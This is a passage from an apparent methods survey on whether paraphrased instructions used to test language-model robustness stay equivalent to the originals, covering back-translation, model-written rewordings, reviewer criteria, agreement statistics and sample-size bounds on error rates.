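Comparing every wording with the original is enough if equivalence is strict. If the same responses satisfy instructions A and B, and the same responses satisfy A and C, then the same responses satisfy B and C. This doesn't always hold for approximate equivalence, because B and C may each differ slightly from A in opposite directions, and so may differ more from each other. This is a concern for ParaRel, which uses Bhagat and Hovy's looser idea of a paraphrase and scores a model on all pairs of patterns. A relation with 20 patterns has 190 pairs, and comparing each pattern with the original covers only 19 of them.

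How much damage one bad shared template does depends on the size of the bank. Suppose a task has $n$ templates and one of them asks for something different, so that a faultless model gives it a different answer on every item. The bad template takes part in $n-1$ of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and the share of spoiled comparisons is

$$\frac{n-1}{n(n-1)/2} = \frac{2}{n}.$$

With five templates, the faultless model appears inconsistent in 40% of comparisons. With twenty it still does so in 10%.

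Adding more items doesn't protect against a defect in a shared template. If 1,000 items each have their own paraphrase, and each paraphrase independently has a 10% chance of being defective, about 100 comparisons will be bad, usually between 80 and 120. If all 1,000 items instead share one reworded template with the same 10% chance of a defect, there is a 90% chance that no comparisons are bad and a 10% chance that all of them are. The expected number is 100 in both cases. A larger sample makes the proportion of bad comparisons more predictable when paraphrases fail independently, but when a shared template is defective, it only gives a more precise measurement of the wrong thing. JudgeSense's withdrawn template, which reversed the meaning of YES and NO, had this kind of shared defect.

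A template can also suit some items better than others, and a reader who sees only the template may miss this. In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) found awkward templates in six of ParaRel's relations. "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh" is understandable, but people say "died in Edinburgh". "Died at" would have been fine before the name of a hospital. In other cases the problem was the filler, as in "Solar Mass is named after Sun".

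Hagström and colleagues also found facts that made the consistency test unreliable. The test assumes one correct answer, but the data listed both Sony and Nintendo as the producer of the same games console. For the relation between a place and its official language, 280 of 900 entries were duplicates of this sort, so they dropped the relation. Their cleaned version has 30 relations and 21,830 facts. Awkward wording, such as "died at Edinburgh", affected the consistency of every model they tested. The meaning is clear, so this is arguably genuine sensitivity to wording, but the wording is odd English, and a researcher studying ordinary rephrasing would need to exclude those cases.

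Researchers still use small banks. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) tests every model with the same few prompt wordings, most of which have a slot for the word "paraphrase" or "translation". One wording describes the model as a judge "specialised in" detecting whatever the slot contains. "Paraphrase detection" is a familiar task, but "translation detection" sounds like checking whether a text is a translation, which isn't the test's purpose. Another wording deliberately reverses the label. This works if the scoring reverses it too, but raw answers aren't comparable across the bank.

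### Back-translation

Back-translation doesn't need a human writer. A program translates the instruction into another language, called the pivot, and then translates the result back into English. Most sentences have several good translations, so the final wording often differs from the original.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, describe the procedure for short fill-in-the-blank prompts:

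1. Translate the original prompt into German and keep seven candidate translations.
2. Translate each of these back into English, again keeping seven, which gives 49 candidates.
3. Score each candidate by its round-trip probability and keep the top 40.

If $\hat t$ is the original prompt, $\bar t$ the German version and $t$ the final English, the score is

$$P_{\text{forward}}(\bar t \mid \hat t)\cdot P_{\text{backward}}(t \mid \bar t).$$

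This kind of paraphrasing may turn "x shares a border with y" into "x has a common border with y" or "x adjoins y". The selection is lenient, removing at most nine of 49 candidates. This suited Jiang and colleagues because they wanted prompts that would draw more facts out of a model, and they went on to choose or weight prompts by accuracy. Using the best single prompt for each relation, from a pool that also included prompts extracted from Wikipedia, raised one model's accuracy from 31.1% to 34.1%. A change in a prompt's meaning doesn't matter much for that purpose as long as the prompt gets the right answer, but it matters a great deal if a researcher treats the prompts as equivalent. Elazar's group later had to filter this automatically generated collection by hand.

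Back-translation can lose a requirement. Suppose the instruction is "List the reasons the author gives" and the pivot language is Japanese, in which nouns usually have the same form in the singular and the plural. A natural translation is *Chosha ga agete iru riyū o nobete kudasai*, where *riyū* can mean "reason" or "reasons". The program that translates it back has only the Japanese sentence as input, so it may produce "reason" and drop the request for more than one.

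Suppose the forward translation has a probability of 0.6. Given the Japanese, "State the reason given by the author" has a probability of 0.5 and "State the reasons given by the author" has a probability of 0.3. The round-trip scores are 0.30 and 0.18, so the singular version ranks higher even though the original was plural. The formula can't prevent this error because it scores only the translation into Japanese and the translation back, both of which are good, and never compares the final English with the original.

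If a passage contains three reasons, the original instruction requires all three. A model given the singular version could reasonably state only the main one, and would then fail a scoring rule that requires three. If the passage contains only one reason, both versions have the same answer and the error goes unnoticed. German would have preserved the plural here. Other pivot languages can lose other distinctions. Turkish uses one pronoun for "he", "she" and "it", so "Summarise what she proposes" can come back as "Summarise what he proposes", which is a different task if a man and a woman both make proposals in the passage.

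The choice of pivot language therefore involves a trade-off. In *Multilingual Whispers*, Federmann, Elachqar and Quirk (2019) had people rate paraphrases from several sources, including expert and non-expert writers, human translators and translation software. The software did relatively well, especially when the pivot was related to the original language, and human translators did not reliably beat it. The software's paraphrases were also about as diverse as the experts'. But *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) cites the same work as finding that unrelated pivots tend to give more diverse paraphrases, and uses Japanese for that reason. A distant language forces more rewording, but it is also more likely to lack a distinction that English makes.

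Other evaluations are less favourable. *Zero-Shot Paraphrase Generation with Multilingual Language Models* (2019) reports that round-trip translation "can sometimes run into serious semantic drift". One sample output is "Then eric has a code." But the paper proposes a rival method, and a few samples are weak evidence of how often this drift occurs.

In a larger comparison, Niu, Yavuz and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Paraphrasing with Pretrained Language Models*, asked raters to choose between paraphrases from the paper's model and those in ParaNMT, a large dataset made by translating Czech sentences into English. Across 200 examples, with two raters each, the raters preferred the model's paraphrase 49.5% of the time and the translated one 36.0%. Agreement between raters was only fair, with a kappa of 0.35. The raters judged overall quality, so a more fluent paraphrase could win even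 if it was less faithful to the original.

None of these results measures how often reworded instructions stay valid. Federmann's group and Niu's group had people rate ordinary sentences, where changing a plural to a singular may do no harm. The old error rates may also overstate current errors, because translation software has improved a lot since 2020. But even a perfect translator couldn't reliably recover whether a noun was singular or plural, because that information is missing from the Japanese sentence.

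Researchers can prevent some losses of meaning by requiring paraphrases to keep certain words. *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (2022) obtains about 100 prompts per task by having GPT-3 paraphrase a few handwritten prompts, then back-translating the results through eight languages close to English, with eight more added if there are too few new wordings. For some tasks, the procedure accepts a candidate only if it keeps certain words or remains a question. A prompt about translating a word, for example, must still contain that word and the name of the target language. This protects the obvious content, but someone has to decide in advance which words are essential, and few people would think to include small details such as the plural ending of "reasons".

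A checklist of requirements works better for complicated instructions. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) uses one for one-way translation of 541 prompts whose constraints a program can verify. Annotators compare each translation with the English, confirm that each listed constraint still makes sense in the new language, and correct any errors. The same list would also work for back-translation, and a reviewer could use it without knowing the pivot language.

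People still use back-translation in 2026, though recent studies that apply it to instructions are hard to find. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* translates model-written sentences from English to Japanese and back to separate their style from their content. It counts features over a large collection of sentences, so an occasional mistranslation has little effect on its results. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) uses a language model to back-translate benchmark texts through a pivot language chosen at random from a list that includes Turkish and Arabic. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the round trip many times, using each English result as the input to the next. The original is not available after the first pass, so a lost distinction can return only by chance.

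Researchers now more often prompt a language model to reword instructions or test questions directly. Alkaeed and colleagues did this for their medical questions. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also takes this approach, and describes fully manual paraphrasing as infeasible for benchmarks as large as the ones it uses.

### Trained paraphrase models

Before prompting became common, researchers who wanted paraphrases in bulk often trained a model to write them. The main difficulty is that such a model tends to copy its input, since a copy keeps the meaning of the original. To discourage copying, Niu and colleagues use a rule that applies whenever the model produces a word from the original sentence. The rule may block the model from producing the original's next word immediately afterwards. The block lasts for one step, so the word can still appear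 later. For example, "I like apples and oranges" can become "I like oranges and apples".

That swap is harmless in a sentence about fruit, but order can matter in an instruction. "Translate the passage and summarise it" suggests a translation followed by a summary, while "Summarise the passage and translate it" suggests a summary in the other language. A method that pushes a model to depart from the original wording also pushes it to change the words that state requirements, unless the researcher protects them.

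Bandel, Aharonov and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Controlled Paraphrase Generation*, let the user decide how far to depart from the original. Their model, QCPG, takes a sentence together with three numbers:

- The semantic value sets how similar the meaning should be.
- The syntactic value sets how different the sentence structure should be. It counts the edits needed to turn one sentence's grammatical tree into the other's, after removing the words.
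- The lexical value sets how different the words should be, ignoring their order. It counts the character edits needed to turn one set of words into the other.

Some sentences can be reworded more than others, so the user sets these values relative to what is typical for each sentence. *Linguistically-Controlled Paraphrase Generation* (2024) extends the idea to 40 linguistic attributes and adds a quality check during generation.

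Controls like these suit experiments on wording sensitivity because a researcher can change structure while leaving most of the words alone, or the reverse, and see which affects the model more. The semantic control is the weak point because it aims for a high similarity score, which "at least 400 words" and "at most 400 words" could easily get despite their different meanings. Srikanth and colleagues ran QCPG over a range of settings for every sentence, pooled the results, and still had one of the authors read each paraphrase before using it.

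## How are language models used to reword instructions?

A general-purpose language model can reword an instruction without special training. A researcher gives it the instruction, asks for paraphrases, and gets dozens of candidates within minutes. How well these paraphrases keep the original meaning depends partly on what the researcher shows the model and tells it to preserve.

### Rewriting an instruction or rebuilding it

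Mizrahi and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo to generate templates in three ways, each starting from the templates that came with the benchmark:

- Direct rephrasing gives the model the original template and asks it to reword it.
- Describing the task first takes one prompt with several steps. The model writes a description of the task, then writes various new templates for it.
- Rebuilding from examples takes three calls to the model. One call turns the original template into a description of the task. Another produces an instruction from examples of inputs and outputs, and the last turns that instruction and the examples into a template.

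An annotator then accepted or rejected each result. The table gives the validity rates for LMENTRY and for BIG-bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Method | LMENTRY | BIG-bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rephrasing | 88.5% (408 of 461) | 85.4% (627 of 734) |
| Describing the task first | 96.0% (1,234 of 1,286) | 81.3% (630 of 775) |
| Rebuilding from examples | 78.8% (514 of 652) | 85.9% (937 of 1,091) |

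These are 2024 results for GPT-3.5-Turbo, so they are a poor guide to how often current models get a rewording wrong. The annotator checked only coherence and relevance, so a template that dropped a small requirement could still pass.

Describing the task first had the highest rate on LMENTRY but the lowest on BIG-bench Hard. One plausible reason is that most LMENTRY tasks fit in a short sentence, such as "write a word without the letter e", so a description loses little. BIG-bench Hard tasks, such as naming the shape that a string of drawing commands produces, take longer to specify. The gaps on BIG-bench Hard are small, though, and the templates are not independent, because if the model misdescribes a task, every template it writes from that description is likely to be wrong in the same way.

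Direct rephrasing works better for detailed instructions because the model works from the original words and can carry over each requirement. A method that rebuilds the instruction keeps only what appears in the description or the examples. Suppose the original is "Summarise the passage in one sentence without giving any numbers", and the model describes the task as "summarising short passages". Templates written from that description may ask for a summary of any length, with or without numbers. The single-prompt method at least gives the model the original while it writes, whereas the last of the three calls works from an instruction and examples that earlier calls have already processed.

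Examples are an especially poor guide to what an instruction requires. Suppose the task is to pick the longer of two words, and the examples are "cat, horse → horse" and "tea, window → window". Both examples also fit "pick the word that comes later in the alphabet" and "repeat the second word". Adding "zebra, caterpillar → caterpillar" rules out the alphabetical rule but not the second-word rule. Prohibitions are even harder to infer. If three sample summaries contain no numbers, the instruction may have banned them, or the passages may not have contained any.

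A model that rebuilds an instruction makes more errors than one that rewrites it directly, but it is less tied to the original sentence and may find wordings that a direct rewrite would not. Researchers who mainly want variety may accept the extra errors, particularly as Mizrahi and colleagues found that removing the invalid templates barely changed the models' rankings.

### Telling the model what to keep

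Later studies often ask a language model to rephrase text directly, following a list of rules. Most do this with test questions, but the same rules are useful for instruction templates.

The simplest rule for rewording a problem is to keep its numbers unchanged. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reworded school mathematics problems in 11 languages to test whether models had memorised the answers. The paraphrases could change the wording and the order of the text, but had to preserve every numerical value and mathematical expression. A program can check most of this by comparing the numbers in the two versions.

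Checking that a paraphrase keeps the same numbers and names doesn't show whether each number still refers to the same thing. "Tom has 3 more apples than Ann" and "Ann has 3 more apples than Tom" contain the same number and names, but the answers differ. The paraphrase also needs to preserve units. If "How many minutes does the journey take?" becomes "How long does the journey take?", then "2 hours" becomes a good answer, even though the original question requires an answer in minutes.

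Liu and colleagues also made the opposite kind of edit, changing one number in each problem to make the original answer incorrect. Like paraphrases, these edits can fail. When the researchers had another model check them, about 10% left the answer unchanged.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) applied a short list of rules on a much larger scale. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, almost 265,000 in all. The rules were to preserve the meaning, avoid negations, keep questions as questions, and complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way". The model refused fewer than 0.1% of the questions, typically because they contained explicit language.

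A rule against negations is sensible when the original has none, since it prevents reversals like the one in JudgeSense's withdrawn template. The rule is riskier for a question like "Which of these is not a mammal?" The model has to break the rule or find a positive wording, such as "Which of these falls outside the mammals?" If it just drops "not", the correct answer changes.

The rule about fragments could also lead a model to give away the answer. Many multiple-choice questions stop mid-sentence so that one of the options can finish them. A model can safely reword "The largest planet in the solar system is" as "Which planet is the largest in the solar system?", but if it followed the rule literally, it might write "The largest planet in the solar system is Jupiter".

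Reading a sample of the paraphrases would show how often this happened, but the researchers left manual checks for later work. They inferred that the paraphrases were sound from how 34 models answered them, and offered three observations in support:

- The more paraphrases they included, the more distinct answers the models gave to each question.
- Adding the paraphrases in reverse order produced nearly the same pattern.
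- Average accuracy was 0.54 on both the first and the fifth paraphrase.

None of these patterns is good evidence that the paraphrases are equivalent. Adding a wording to a set can never reduce the number of distinct answers the set produces, so the first pattern would appear whether or not the paraphrases kept their meaning. The other two suggest that early and late paraphrases were similar in quality, but that quality could have been poor.

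This matters because small error rates add up over five paraphrases. On average, between 15% and 30% of questions drew more than one answer from a model across the six wordings. Suppose each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of changing the correct answer. A model that never made a mistake would then change its answer at least once on

$$1-(1-0.05)^5 \approx 23\%$$

of questions. Meaning drift probably doesn't explain the whole effect, since some of the most accurate models answered the same paraphrases with high consistency. But the validation can't show how much of it came from drift.

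*Same Question, Different Answers* uses GPT-4.1-mini to paraphrase one question at a time, following one randomly chosen cue. The cue may be structural, such as reordering the clauses or switching between active and passive, or it may set a tone, such as formal or supportive. The prompts forbid any change to the question's meaning, intent or sentiment, and those that set a tone also forbid changes to its assumptions. The same model then checks each paraphrase for added or removed constraints.

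The ban on new constraints would be even more useful for instructions than for factual questions. If asked for a polite version of "Summarise the passage", a model might write "Could you briefly summarise the passage?", which softens the request but also calls for a shorter summary. One of the structural cues is to compress the sentence slightly, and a model following it could easily cut a small word like "only". General rules like "keep the meaning" don't specify which details must be preserved, but a researcher who has already listed an instruction's requirements can put that list in the prompt.

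### Changing one linguistic feature at a time

Free rewriting usually changes vocabulary, word order and tone together, so a researcher can't tell which changes affected the responses. Wahle argues that researchers should break paraphrases down into types, which are the specific linguistic changes between one wording and another.

A paraphrase of "Summarise the passage in one sentence" can change only the verb, as in "Sum up the passage in one sentence", or only the order, as in "In one sentence, summarise the passage". If a model responds differently to the reordered version but not to the new verb, that is some evidence that the order caused the change. A single result could be due to chance, so the pattern would have to hold across many templates.

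This only works if each version changes the intended feature and nothing else. Wahle finds that even advanced models struggle to handle individual paraphrase types, so a model asked to change the word order may also change the words. Prompts reworded by models trained on paraphrase types produced average gains of between 6.0% and 6.4% on writing titles, completing texts and summarising them. But these gains don't show that the original and reworded prompts were equivalent, because a reworded prompt can also improve a score by adding helpful detail.

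Brittlebench, by Romanou and colleagues, uses three broader categories of rewording. GPT-4o changed the words of benchmark questions, changed their sentence structure, or reworded them freely. The table shows average accuracy (%) on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Model tested | Original | New words | New structure | Free rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
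| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 69.1 | 68.3 | 69.4 |
| Qwen-32b | 81.5 | 81.1 | 81.0 | 81.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70b | 66.4 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1-70b | 64.7 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1-8b | 43.5 | 46.2 | 45.3 | 46.7 |

Seven of the eight models in the study scored lowest on the paraphrases with a new structure. The differences between the three kinds of paraphrase were small, at most 1.5 points within any model. They could mean that unfamiliar structures are slightly harder, or that GPT-4o makes more mistakes when it restructures a sentence. Separate validity rates for each kind would help to settle this. About 98% of the three annotators' ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5, but the ratings measured general quality and covered all the paraphrases together.

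### Do model-written paraphrases make questions easier?

GPT-4o wrote three kinds of paraphrase, which lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by at most 0.4 points and GPT-5's by at most 5.7. Two of the Llama models scored higher on all three kinds than on the original instructions. Typos and other word-level damage lowered scores more, by up to 6.5 points for Claude and 9.3 for GPT-5.

Romanou and colleagues offer two explanations for the mostly mild effect of paraphrasing. Models may handle free rewording better than typos and stray spaces. Alternatively, GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by rewriting them in more standard language, or in a style that models handle well because a model wrote it. If so, a small loss of accuracy would make models look better at handling people's own phrasing than they are.

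Srikanth and colleagues found that human paraphrases varied more than machine ones, which fits the idea that paraphrasing standardises language. The Llama models' gains also fit, but Llama 3.1-70b's gain of about 2 points became a loss of 3 to 4 with the same kinds of paraphrase when the prompt included worked examples. If the paraphrases were simply easier, they should have helped in both settings.

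GPT-5's score fell the most under paraphrasing, even though OpenAI also made GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases. That is hard to reconcile with a simple preference for familiar text. But paraphrasing may not explain much of the drop. Adding spaces around punctuation lowered GPT-5's score by 3.7 points and no other model's by more than 1.1, so something about its setup seems to have made it do worse after almost any edit to the question. The estimated drop from paraphrasing is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 12.4 points depending on which benchmarks are included, and each prompt ran only once.

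In other studies, models often did worse on model-written paraphrases. When Mizrahi and colleagues tested four OpenAI models on LMENTRY, the original instructions beat the estimated average over paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, the average accuracy of all 13 models on a set of school mathematics problems fell by 3.3 to 6.4 points when the paraphrases were included. Part of these losses could come from meaning drift, or from memorisation, because a model that saw the original question in training loses that advantage when the wording changes. Standardised wording might still help in these experiments, but by less than the other effects hurt.

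*Same Question, Different Answers* also had models paraphrase a question themselves before answering it. On a test of obscure facts, six of seven models then gave more correct answers, but most of the six also gave many more wrong answers because they declined to answer less often. GPT-3.5-Turbo's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% of questions, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from about 19% to 15%. For that model, at least, paraphrasing seems to have increased guessing more than it improved recall.

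A direct test would give the same models human and machine paraphrases of the same questions, and check both sets for changes in meaning in the same way. If the models were more accurate on the machine paraphrases, and those paraphrases were no more likely to have changed the meaning, standardised language would be a good explanation.

Even if model-written paraphrases are no easier overall, an average over them gives more weight to the wordings the generator tends to produce. More than half of the generated LMENTRY templates came from one method, describing the task first. Average performance over these templates partly reflects how GPT-3.5-Turbo phrases instructions, and real users may phrase them quite differently. Weighting the methods equally would fix the imbalance between them, but all the wordings would still come from one model.

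### When the model that writes the paraphrases is also tested

Studies that compare several models often use one of them to write the paraphrases. This could favour that model, because it may follow its own phrasing more easily and may misread an instruction the same way when paraphrasing it and when answering it.

A misreading could matter with the ambiguous LMENTRY question about length. Suppose the original is "Compare the length of whale and caterpillar. Which one is longer?" and the paraphrasing model interprets it as a question about animals. It might write "Which animal is longer, a whale or a caterpillar?" When the researcher tests that same model on both versions, it answers "whale" each time and looks stable. A rival that correctly treats the original as a question about word length answers "caterpillar" and then "whale", so it looks unstable. If the paraphrasing model also checks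 the paraphrases for equivalence, it will probably approve this one.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, GPT-4.1-mini writes the paraphrases, checks them, and is one of the 13 models tested. Its answers to the original questions disagreed with its majority answers across wordings on 2.7% of the school mathematics problems and 4.1% of a harder set, the lowest rates of any model on both. But GPT-4.1's rates were only slightly higher, at 3.1% and 4.9%, and its rate was lower than GPT-4.1-mini's on a test of common misconceptions, at 9.1% against 11.1%. GPT-4.1-mini's average accuracy on the school problems also fell slightly more than GPT-4.1's when the problems were reworded. Any advantage GPT-4.1-mini got from writing the paraphrases was therefore small.

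The researchers also repeated the analysis of the school problems using only paraphrases that both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 accepted. GPT-4.1-mini still had the lowest disagreement rate, at 1.4% compared with 2.0% for GPT-4.1. A second judge can catch misreadings that GPT-4.1-mini missed, but it can't remove any advantage from familiar phrasing, because GPT-4.1-mini wrote all the remaining paraphrases. Testing for that advantage would require a second set of paraphrases written by a different model, to see whether each of the two models is more stable on its own set than on the other's.

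## What can human reviewers establish about equivalence?

Studies that use paraphrases often report that human reviewers accepted nearly all of a sample. The conclusion this supports depends a good deal on the question the reviewers were asked.

### Good paraphrase, same meaning or same task?

Romanou and colleagues had three AI experts rate GPT-4o's paraphrases of benchmark questions from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) asked native speakers whether two sentences make the same factual claim. Subasic and colleagues asked whether two judging prompts "require the same evaluation task". A reviewer could reasonably judge the same pair differently depending on the question, as in the illustrative verdicts below.

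| Original and rewording | Good paraphrase? | Same meaning? | Same task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Summarise the passage in one sentence without giving any numbers." / "In one sentence the passage, with no numbers in it, summarise." | No, it reads badly | Yes | Yes |
| "Put a book in the side table." / "The side table is missing a book." | Doubtful | No, a command became a statement | Yes, if the agent should treat hints as requests |
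| "Is the response understandable?" / "Is the response clear and easy to comprehend?" | Yes | Roughly | Not for a response that readers can follow only with effort |

Only the last column matches the premise that the two instructions are equivalent. On a scale of paraphrase quality, a reader can reasonably give 4 out of 5 to a well-written paraphrase that omits one small requirement. A question about meaning comes closer to testing equivalence, but it suits statements better than instructions.

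Even when reviewers are asked about the task, their ratings can be hard to interpret. Subasic and colleagues showed three annotators each pair of prompts within a group, and the average equivalence rating was 76 out of 100, or about 4 on a five-point scale. It is more likely that most pairs were fine and a few were bad than that every pair was slightly imperfect, because the annotators' kappa was 0.78, and kappa is rarely that high when every pair gets nearly the same rating. An automatic measure of similarity gave the same prompts an average of 0.93 out of 1.

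One group of these prompts may show what the weaker pairs look like. All five versions ask a judge to rate an AI assistant's answer from 1 to 10, but they list different criteria. The original lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Another lists accuracy, completeness and whether the answer fully addresses the question, and a third lists clarity, usefulness and appropriateness. An accurate but muddled answer deserves a higher mark under the second list than under the third. A reader could still say that the versions set the same task, since each asks for a rating out of ten.

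The models' scores agreed poorly across those five prompts, with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.28. Agreement was 0.69 for a group of nearly interchangeable prompts that ask whether evidence supports an answer. Meaning drift could explain part of the gap, but grading overall quality is also more subjective than checking an answer against evidence.

A more precise question would be "Can you think of a response that is right under one wording and wrong under the other?" It follows from the definition of equivalent instructions, and a reviewer who says yes has to give an example that others can check.

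The figures in Brittlebench need the most careful reading. About 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5, but this doesn't mean that 98% of the paraphrases preserved the task. In a separate check, GPT-5 judged 2,400 word-level edits (typos, merged words, split words, and deletions of small words such as "of") and found five failures. Romanou and colleagues therefore report that 99.8% of the cases they checked preserve all crucial information, a figure that covers only these edits and not the paraphrases.

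For those edits, the researchers applied their criterion that the answer stays the same and no information is missing. They asked a looser question about paraphrases, which have more room to change the meaning. Even for typos, the 99.8% figure may be too high. Three experts labelled 35 pairs for each combination of benchmark and edit, and GPT-5's labels matched theirs 94% of the time. If GPT-5 also flagged almost none of those pairs, the experts must have flagged about 6% of them.

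### Setting the rules before anyone reads

Reviewers give more consistent answers if they know in advance which differences matter. Karne needed 300 sentences with paraphrases in English, Russian and Serbian, to test whether labels for the internal features of a language model hold across languages. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the English paraphrases and translated them into the other two languages. The reviewers had to reject a paraphrase if it did any of the following:

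- flipped a negation
- changed a number
- changed or left out a name or date
- changed the tense in a way that affected the meaning
- changed the modality, as when "may" becomes "will"
- reversed a comparison
- swapped the subject and the object
- added, weakened or omitted anything else that altered the claim

Differences in style or word order alone were not grounds for rejection. For paraphrased instructions, the list of grounds would need further entries, such as the loss of "only" or a change in the form of the answer.

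The reviewers judged meaning and naturalness separately, and accepted a paraphrase unchanged only if it passed both tests. They accepted 96.0% of the English paraphrases, 90.7% of the Russian and 70.7% of the Serbian. Only 10 of the 28 rejected Russian paraphrases had a fault in meaning, compared with 11 of 12 in English and 74 of 88 in Serbian. Russian and English therefore had similar rates of meaning errors (3.3% and 3.7%), although the reviewers rejected Russian paraphrases more than twice as often. The Serbian rate was 24.7%.

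When reviewers rejected a paraphrase, they wrote a corrected one, typically changing one to three words. Karne kept the corrections in the dataset but flagged them, so readers can see how much of the dataset came from the model and how much from the reviewers, and can compare results on accepted and corrected sentences. Karne found no robust difference between the two sets of results.

Kim and colleagues gave the reviewers in their study of household agents different criteria. Two commands counted as equivalent if the object, place, handling and count were the same, even if the "tone, sentence structure, or question form" differed. Reviewers who followed this rule could not reject "is the book in the sidetable yet?" as a request to move the book just because it is a question. Their verdicts therefore show that the paraphrases meet the rule, but not that people in general would take such a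 question as a request.

Kim and colleagues built a second benchmark from simulated science tasks and gave three other annotators the same rule, but some still objected to indirect wording. For example, one rewording turned an instruction to determine whether a paper clip conducts electricity into the remark that "it remains a mystery" whether it does, and an annotator thought this didn't clearly tell the agent to do anything.

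The annotators were unpaid volunteers from the research group, so they had some reason to want the benchmark to succeed. To limit the influence of this, the instructions didn't mention an expected rate of agreement or hint at which answer would favour the benchmark, and the annotators finished before anyone had tested an agent on the paraphrases. These precautions help, but the annotators could probably still guess that the researchers hoped for a high acceptance rate.

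Three people judged each of 328 household pairs. They accepted 289 unanimously and split on the other 39. The researchers then accepted 30 of the split pairs and rejected nine, which left 319 valid pairs. The rejected pairs included "love apple" for a tomato, "cackleberry" for an egg and "saucepan" for a pot.

A simple majority vote would have accepted 324 pairs, so at least five of the nine failures had won a majority. On the 145 pairs in the science benchmark, the researchers were more lenient than the voters, finding only one failure where majorities had rejected three pairs. The final counts depend partly on the judgment of researchers who knew what was at stake, so it helps that Kim and colleagues also published the votes.

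### Why kappa can be low when nearly every pair is valid

Mizrahi and colleagues had a second annotator check 15 of their generated templates per task. The counts below follow from the percentages they report.

| Benchmark | Both accept | Both reject | Disagree | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMENTRY (150 templates) | 129 | 14 | 7 | 0.953 | 0.774 |
| BIG-bench Hard (225 templates) | 195 | 11 | 19 | 0.916 | 0.491 |

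Agreement was high on both benchmarks, but kappa was much lower on BIG-bench Hard. Kappa compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

On BIG-bench Hard, each annotator accepted about 91% of the templates. Two people who accepted 91% at random would agree on $0.909^2 + 0.091^2 \approx 0.835$ of them. That leaves little room for improvement on chance, and the annotators achieved about half of it:

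$$\kappa \approx \frac{0.916 - 0.835}{1 - 0.835} \approx 0.49.$$

In an extreme case, two reviewers read 100 pairs and each rejects two, with no overlap. They agree on 96% of the pairs, yet kappa is about −0.02, slightly worse than chance.

For this reason, Karne uses a different statistic, Gwet's AC1, which assumes less chance agreement when nearly every item gets the same label. For Russian, AC1 was 0.87, while kappa for the same judgments would be about 0.2. Both figures are based on 100 sentences that two reviewers read independently. Two sentences were flagged by both reviewers, and another 11 by one reviewer but not the other. If all the flags were correct, the reviewers found an average of 7.5 faulty sentences each, out of at least 13.

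A low kappa can therefore indicate that reviewers agree about the good paraphrases but not about the bad ones, which experimenters most want to catch. Of the 30 BIG-bench Hard templates that at least one annotator rejected, both annotators rejected only 11. Publishing the counts, as in the table, gives readers more information than either statistic does.

When two reviewers read the same sentence, Karne adopted a correction if either asked for one. This rule makes sense if reviewers miss many errors, but 200 of the 300 sentences in each language had only one reviewer.

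Planted errors can also change kappa. If the two reviewers in the extreme case also read five obviously wrong paraphrases and both reject all five, kappa rises from −0.02 to about 0.69, although they agree no better about the real paraphrases. In Brittlebench, about 5% of the items that annotators rated were deliberately poor paraphrases, and kappa was 0.78. Romanou and colleagues added these items to show annotators the low end of the scale and to check that they used the scale consistently. If the kappa includes these items, they may account for much of it. The figure of 98% rated 4 or 5 probably excludes them, because if annotators rated every planted error below 4, at most about 95% of all ratings could be 4 or 5.

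### How many pairs are enough?

A sample without errors does not show that the whole set is free of them. If a share $p$ of all paraphrases is defective, the chance of finding none in a random sample of $n$ is $(1-p)^n$. The largest error rate that is still compatible with a clean sample, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

A researcher who checks 50 paraphrases and finds no errors can conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below 5.8%. Ruling out an error rate above 5% takes 59 pairs without errors, and ruling out one above 1% takes 299.

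The 328 household pairs contained nine errors, or 2.7%, with a 95% interval from about 1.5% to 5.1%. If that range held across all 6,554 paraphrases in Kim and colleagues' benchmark, roughly 95 to 340 instructions would be defective. One of the 145 science pairs failed, or 0.7%, with an interval from 0.1% to 3.8%. The intervals overlap, so the samples are weak evidence that the science paraphrases are better.

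These intervals assume that errors are independent. But a bad name like "cackleberry" can appear in several instructions, and a bad template affects many items, so the real uncertainty is probably wider.

An average error rate can also hide differences between types of paraphrase. All nine failures came from renamed objects or places, and only ten of the 29 types of paraphrase in the sample replace those names with synonyms. If the sample was spread evenly, about 113 pairs had such replacements, and their error rate was about 8%. That is much too small to explain why the agents did so badly with new names, since one agent's success rate fell from 89% to 12%. In an experiment with a smaller effect, though, errors concentrated in one type of paraphrase could account for much of the result.

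### Errors that reviewers miss

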